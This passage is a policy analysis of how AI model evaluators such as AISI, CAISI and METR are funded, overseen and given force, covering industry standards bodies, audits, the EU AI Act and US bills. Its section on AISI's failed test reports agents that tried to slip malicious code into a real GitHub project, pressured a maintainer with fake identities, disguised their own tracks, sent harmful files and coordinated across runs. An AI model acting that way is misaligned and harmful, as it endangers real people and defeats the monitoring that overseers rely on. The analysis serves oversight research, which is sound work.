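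The board also relies on technical help from the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines can supply experts to gather facts, but the board's staff write the analysis and conclusions. Courts can't use the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide what they know.

| What influence depends on | Car-testing programmes | Transportation safety board | AISI and CAISI |
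|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the product or the evidence | They can buy the car | It can legally demand evidence | They need the developer's consent before release |
| Comparing products | One procedure and one scale | It studies one accident at a time | Mostly only within a single report |
| Getting an answer | Buyers can choose another car | The transport department must reply | Nobody has to reply |
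| Forcing a change | Regulators can | Regulators and Congress can | The US government has restricted some models; Britain has no AI regulator that can |

A duty to reply would be easy to copy. If AISI reported a dozen flaws, the developer would have to state within a set time which ones it had fixed and why it had left the rest. It could still release the model, and AISI could keep the details secret until the fixes were in place. But there would be a record of any finding the developer ignored, and the transportation board relies mostly on this kind of record.

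### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Evaluators without legal power depend on trust for their influence, but outsiders have reasons to question both evaluators and developers. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remain about the field's science and independence.

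In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, the AI firm that worked with AISI on early tests of safeguards and now belongs to Accenture, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have about as much access as an employee and can check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet cover what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

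Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. That is $200 million a year each, about 20 times CAISI's budget and two and a half times AISI's. The money could make private evaluators better equipped than public ones, but it comes largely from a company they are supposed to judge. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

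A pooled fund would weaken the link between payment and results. Developers could pay in according to their size, and someone else could assign the evaluators, so that a firm that wrote a harsh report would not lose its next job. The American insurers' institute has an even better arrangement, because its funders pay out when cars are dangerous. Few people who pay for AI evaluations have such a direct financial interest in finding faults.

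The right to publish matters as much as the money. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, which they wrote for METR. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't independently check the facts behind it.

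METR has since obtained better terms. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and the team will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. But Anthropic chose METR, and it could choose a different evaluator next time.

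Taxpayers fund AISI, so it avoids this problem, but it still has close ties to developers. It recruited leading staff from Google DeepMind and other laboratories, which helped build the companies' trust, according to CEPA's article. People also leave AISI for the industry. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. An evaluator needs people who know how developers build models, and most of them have worked for a developer or could earn more at one. An institute can limit the risk from these ties by requiring staff to declare shares and job offers, and by keeping them off tests of a recent or future employer's models.

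Public evaluators can also come under pressure from their own governments, as the White House's plan to take in three senior CAISI officials suggests. A government competing for AI investment may dislike a damaging report as much as a developer would.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an existing simulated network with a new one. Seven models attempted the challenges, in a total of 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' programs for blocking dangerous hacking requests.

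In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent real people harmful files and tried to plant instructions that other AI systems might obey.

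The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful.

AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. With independent runs, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Because these runs influenced each other, the percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere.

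AISI had given the models internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that well-trained models would not need to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That doesn't fully explain their behavior, because some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

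AISI was also slow to notice the behaviour. It began on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. On 28 July the institute's general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, having reported in April that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

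AISI blamed much of this incident on its own decisions, so it is hard to believe that the incident was a stunt to show off a developer's products. Some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were such stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### The pause, and who checks the evaluator

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test, and introduced live monitoring to flag or block actions outside a test's scope. It had also changed how it designs tests, adding checks that a model can solve the task in the intended way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with these changes.

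A test with restricted internet access may understate what a model could do for real attackers, who have the whole internet. Evaluators could partly make up for this by copying useful websites and tools into the test environment. The pause lasted about two months, during which companies released several powerful models, and it overlapped with the dispute over AISI's access to American models.

Two detailed investigations of the agents' behaviour came out on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had not kept within its limits, and Anthropic published a separate assessment of the same model. Both organisations know the evidence well, but AISI looks better if the model was mainly at fault, and Anthropic looks better if the test was.

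AISI also said in August that it would ask METR for an independent review, although they had not yet agreed on its scope. METR is a sensible choice because it has the right skills and less at stake than the other two. But it now has a team inside Anthropic and uses AISI's software to run its own tests. In such a small field, it would be hard to find a qualified reviewer with no ties to either side.

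Even preparing for an outside review can reveal mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it noticed that its search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software went through about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found no other incident as serious, which is reassuring, though a Claude model was checking other Claude models.

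All four incidents happened in tests from one outside evaluation partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The partner's mistake was different from AISI's, but in both cases the evaluator had put outsiders at risk without their knowledge.

NIST has since published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. Accreditors could require evaluators to follow them, but at present nobody has to. Parliament can question AISI, and auditors can examine its spending, but neither is equipped to read thousands of agent transcripts. AISI chose METR to do the review and planned to agree on its scope with METR, whereas an airline doesn't choose who investigates a crash in the US.

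## Proposals to give evaluation standards force

Suppose a government institute tests an unreleased model and, in 3 of 50 attempts, gets workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer replies that a trained chemist could find the same information elsewhere, and that it will release the model on Monday. In Britain, the institute could repeat its warning but could not stop the release. An evaluation standard has force only if someone decides in advance which results matter and what happens to a developer that ignores them.

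The proposals range from voluntary promises to government licences. They differ in who writes the standard, who does the testing, who pays, what access the tester is guaranteed, and what happens if a model fails.

### Promises without penalties

AISI has chosen the mildest option. In its October 2026 paper on best practice, it argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the methods developers use to manage risk. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the paper as technical guidance on problems that arise while companies train and evaluate models. AISI invites developers to help work out the details but doesn't seek to mandate any of them, so the developer in the example could take part and still release its model on Monday.

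The White House has obtained firmer promises, but these also carry no penalties. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and a committee of each board is to review internal reports on how well the controls work.

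President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Accord sets only broad requirements for outside assessments, so two companies could both comply while using very different tests. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of two signatories, called the Accord a start.

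*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard, though one that leaves questions unanswered. In its favour, the Accord took far less time than a law would have, and it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had resisted new rules.

Then, in early December, the White House's SI (superintelligence) Force gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This deadline is more specific than anything in the Accord, but a company can meet it without giving the auditor much to do.

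Britain has also gathered new pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that have agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as principles for responsible, "human-centred" development, which is too general to show an evaluator how to run a test.

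### An industry standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most advanced models. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous biological and hacking abilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

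Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power. He modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering something similar, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the proposal, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began to plan a body without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026),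 which cites a report in The Information. The companies hoped to launch this Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027.

OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body, but the details come from unnamed people. The fullest account is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that also draws on The Information. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the Authority to run its own as well, but they had not agreed how the two would divide the work.

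Hassabis's proposal would eventually have barred untested models from the American market. The Authority, as reported, has no stated way to do that, and it no longer has the government supervisor that the companies first wanted.

### What the law gives FINRA

FINRA writes rules for about 3,000 brokerage firms, examines them and punishes those that break the rules. It is a private non-profit corporation, and its members pay most of its costs. Much of its power, however, comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and later amendments.

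The Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. The association must discipline members who break its rules or the securities laws. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to court.

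Other powers come from membership. FINRA's rules oblige firms and their employees to hand over documents and answer questions, but it cannot subpoena outsiders. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it cannot sue to collect fines either. It seldom needs to, since a broker who refuses to pay can lose the membership it legally needs to do business. But in 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

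| What FINRA can rely on | Where it comes from | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Firms have to join | Statute | Membership terms undecided |
| A public agency approves the rules | Statute | No government oversight |
| Members must hand over evidence | FINRA's own rules, which the SEC approves | Companies would have to agree by contract |
| Fines, suspensions and expulsions | Statute and FINRA's rules, with review by the SEC | Enforcement powers not set out |
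| An expelled firm can't do business with the public | Statute | A company that left could go on selling its models |

The Authority could copy FINRA's rulebook and committees and still lack most of this. If it told the developer in the nerve agent example to wait, the developer could resign from the Authority and release the model on Monday. Resigning would not break any law, though the developer might lose customers or face awkward questions in Congress.

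### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Even with a statute behind it, an AI body would have far fewer members than FINRA. If three companies shared the costs equally, one that resented a decision could leave and cut the budget by a third. FINRA has thousands of members, and few could afford to give up their business to punish it.

FINRA also mostly judges conduct against records. It can check whether a broker kept a customer's money in the right account. An AI body would have to judge what a model might do when someone uses it in the future, and the Council on Foreign Relations article points out that there is "no settled science" of such assessments. A certificate also goes out of date when the developer updates the model.

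An AI evaluation body would also differ from FINRA in that some of its findings would be national security secrets. It would have to withhold those from the public it was meant to reassure, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for foreign spies. The article, whose three writers include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, also predicts that allied governments would resist standards from an American body that American companies pay for.

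They compare industry funding to the way companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Those credit ratings lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against capture by having more public than industry governors on its board, though some public governors may have, or acquire, interests of their own.

Their solution is to divide the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs benchmarks. Evaluation would be separate from both. Funding the specifications this way seems affordable, because writing them costs much less than running long tests with agents, and even CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for a good deal of drafting. But the body that evaluates the models would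 still need a budget and a right of access, which a separate specification would not provide.

Self-regulation has also failed in finance. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor, which examined it repeatedly without uncovering his fraud. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role in AI but argues that they can't replace public oversight. The Madoff case only partly supports this argument, since the SEC had much greater powers and also missed the fraud. Inspectors need to know what to look for, even when they have the legal power to inspect.

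### Who opposes a standards body, and why

Some opponents think a standards body would have too much power. According to the Wallstreetcn article, the White House plan collapsed because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had both questioned the need for new AI rules, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

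Huang objects because he thinks the danger is exaggerated. He has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is a fair objection to a rule based on a distant scenario, but a weaker one to a rule based on hacking, because agents have already broken into real systems. Nvidia would also lose chip sales in a slowdown.

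The reports give less detail about Zuckerberg's reasons. Meta would have a commercial reason to object, because its main American rivals would write the rules. Both men signed the Accord two months later, so they may object less to safety promises than to an outside body that can delay a release.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A smaller company would worry because testing would take a larger share of its revenue. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, that is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 2% for one that takes in $250 million. Large companies could also set the standard at a level that their own models already meet.

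As a partial answer, the Authority's planners do not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. That spares smaller companies the expense, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so the exemption would leave out some of the releases where testing beforehand matters most.

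Other critics think an industry body would have too little power. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups called for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They argue that developers have not been fully open about times when they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised self-regulation.

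Wallstreetcn quotes another objection, from someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing safety organisation, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another institution. Industry standards are already one of the forum's aims, so the Authority's backers need to explain what it would do that the forum can't. The Authority would add something new by certifying auditors and testing models, but not by issuing a second set of voluntary guidelines.

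### Auditors, and who checks them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. This covers more than a model's scores, and the auditor needs deep access to confidential information. In the nerve agent example, an auditor could check whether the developer had seen similar results in its own tests, had followed its own safety policy, and planned to release the same model the institute had tested.

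Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels because "audit" can mean anything from a week of interviews to permanent inspection. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The level shows readers how much trust an audit deserves, much as the access levels of Charnock and colleagues show what an evaluator could see.

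An audit has force only when a law, customer, investor or insurer requires one. Listed companies, for example, hire financial auditors because the law requires them to. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. The board can punish audit firms for bad audits and answers to the SEC.

AI auditing needs a similar check, because a developer that can choose its auditor can use that choice to get a more favorable result. Suppose a model passes if it completes no more than 10 of 50 dangerous tasks. A model that can complete 25% of such tasks should fail, but it will pass about 26% of the time by luck. If the developer hires three auditors, each with its own 50 tasks, and publishes only the best report, its chance of passing rises to 60% (1 − 0.74³), even if all three auditors are honest. To prevent this, a rule could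 require developers to register each audit before it begins and publish every outcome, leaving out only dangerous details.

Accreditation is the usual way to check a testing firm. An accreditor examines whether a laboratory has competent staff, sound methods and enough independence to run a particular kind of test. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, Britain's national accreditor, does this for laboratories in fields such as medicine and construction. In AI, accreditation would work best for question sets, for which the Network's guide describes a procedure that an accreditor could check. It would be premature for tests of deception, since experts don't yet agree on how to run them. The British government's 2025 plan for AI assurance put the skills and ethics of individual assessors first, an approach that requires less agreement about test methods.

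California is also considering rules for assessors. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that two legislators were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, so that together the bills would set standards for independent assessments. The Standards Authority's plan to certify auditors is less reassuring, because the companies being audited would fund the body that decides who may be an auditor.

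The order of these steps matters too. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". Officials can't refuse to buy models that fail an audit until there are auditors, who first need a written standard to judge models against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to.

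Somebody must also pay for the evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present arrangements unsustainable. A law requiring audits would create steady demand for them, including for lenient ones if developers still chose and paid their auditors.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has most of the powers that other governments are discussing. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which requires outside evaluations in some circumstances, and later by following formal European standards.

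The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

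These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them. The Act also doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release. The developer in the example would have to assess and reduce the risk first, but could then put the model on the European market if it judged the risk acceptable. The AI Office would then have to build a case against it, and in the meantime an open-weight model could spread too widely to be recalled.

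Evaluators also cannot yet supply all the "standardised protocols" required. The Network has agreed on a procedure for question sets, which are the least informative tests of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Until there are agreed procedures for testing AI agents and for human uplift studies, a developer and the AI Office could each run a defensible test and get different answers, and a court might have to choose between them.

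### Bills in Washington and recommendations in London

Congress has three serious proposals before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much a developer must do before releasing a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards.

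The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft in early December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being told to, and allow the government to limit how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

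Licensing and a power to block releases lead to different outcomes when the regulator is uncertain. If the institute's result is 3 successes in 50 and the regulator can't decide what to make of it, a model that needs a licence stays unreleased. If the regulator only has a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the regulator acts in time. The developer therefore has a reason to supply good evidence quickly if it needs a licence, and to wait if it doesn't. The drawback of licensing is that a slow or timid regulator can also hold up harmless models.

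The bills are unlikely to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. President Trump opposes federal legislation, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Developers are also lobbying over the bills' contents. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

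California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no test or pass mark of its own, but unlike the Accord, it lets the state enforce a company's published promises. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to matter well beyond the state.

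Britain has no comparable law, but a committee of MPs wants one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including no legal right of access to models, no independent checks on safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee also wants a definition of acceptable risk, which no evaluator can supply. These are recommendations, and the government has so far preferred to ask companies to cooperate.

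Courts could give standards some force without new legislation. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit because its models hacked Hugging Face. In negligence cases, judges often consider what a competent company in the same field would have done, and a published evaluation standard is useful evidence of that. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a victim of a chemical attack would struggle to prove which model had helped.

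| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Guaranteed access | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (signed September 2026) | Nobody in detail | Companies and outside evaluators | Companies | None | No penalty |
| Hassabis's body (proposed July 2026) | The body | The body | Mostly industry | Up to 30 days, voluntary at first | Eventually, no release in the US |
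| Standards Authority (launch planned by early 2027) | The Authority | Undecided | Presumably its members | Not set out | Not set out |
| Assurance-level audits (research proposal) | Various bodies | Private auditors | Usually the developer | Depends on the level and contract | Depends on who required the audit |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Code of practice, later European standards | Developers, and the AI Office if it investigates | Developers and the EU | The AI Office can demand it | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
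| Three US bills (none passed) | Mainly a new federal regulator | A system the regulator sets up; under SAFE AI, also evaluators inside companies | Government, unless it charges fees | Varies by bill | Government could block the model |

### Should the evaluator also be the regulator?

A government that adopts such a law must decide whether the people who test models should also punish developers. AISI's defenders have good reasons to keep the two jobs apart. Developers have given AISI models without safeguards and have discussed weaknesses with its staff before release. If the same staff could ban the model, developers might involve lawyers in every conversation. CEPA notes that AISI is respected in both Washington and Brussels even though it can't impose decisions on anyone. A British regulator with an interest in British rules might find that respect harder to keep.

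Separating evaluation from regulation also protects scientific candour. AISI can publish results with wide margins of error and admit that its agents got stuck for reasons it doesn't understand. It has also given a frank account of its own failed hacking exercise. Such admissions would be riskier for a regulator that had just blocked a product worth billions, because the company's lawyers would use them against it in court. The regulator might run fewer exploratory tests or publish only what it could defend.

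The opposite danger is that findings change nothing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public assessment differs from a company's own, which is when an independent test is most useful. A regulator without its own evaluators must also rely on the company's evidence or wait for another body to set aside time for a test.

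American experience casts some doubt on the claim that regulatory power drives companies away. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June. In August Anthropic and OpenAI were still discussing the government's testing framework with officials. They may have cooperated because of the department's power. But American companies can hardly avoid their own government, whereas they could delay a model's release in Britain or not release it there at all, so the same approach might work less well for AISI.

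One body can have the power to examine a model while another decides whether to stop its release. American accident investigators can demand evidence but can't ground an aircraft, and the transport department has to answer their recommendations. Britain could give AISI a legal right to test models, require developers to reply to its findings, and have a minister or a separate regulator decide on the release by a deadline. The European Union has a weaker version of this division, since the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model but makes the decision itself.

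Companies would still know that a bad result could reach someone with the power to act on it, so AISI would probably lose some of the informal help it gets now. It could reduce the loss by agreeing to keep early findings confidential while the developer fixes a fault, unless the danger is immediate. This seems better than the present arrangement, in which AISI keeps everyone's goodwill but can lose access at another government's request.

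It would also rightly leave the hardest decision, whether the public should accept a risk, to someone voters can remove. With 3 successes in 50 attempts, for example, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The institute can report that range and explain what a malicious user would still need to do.
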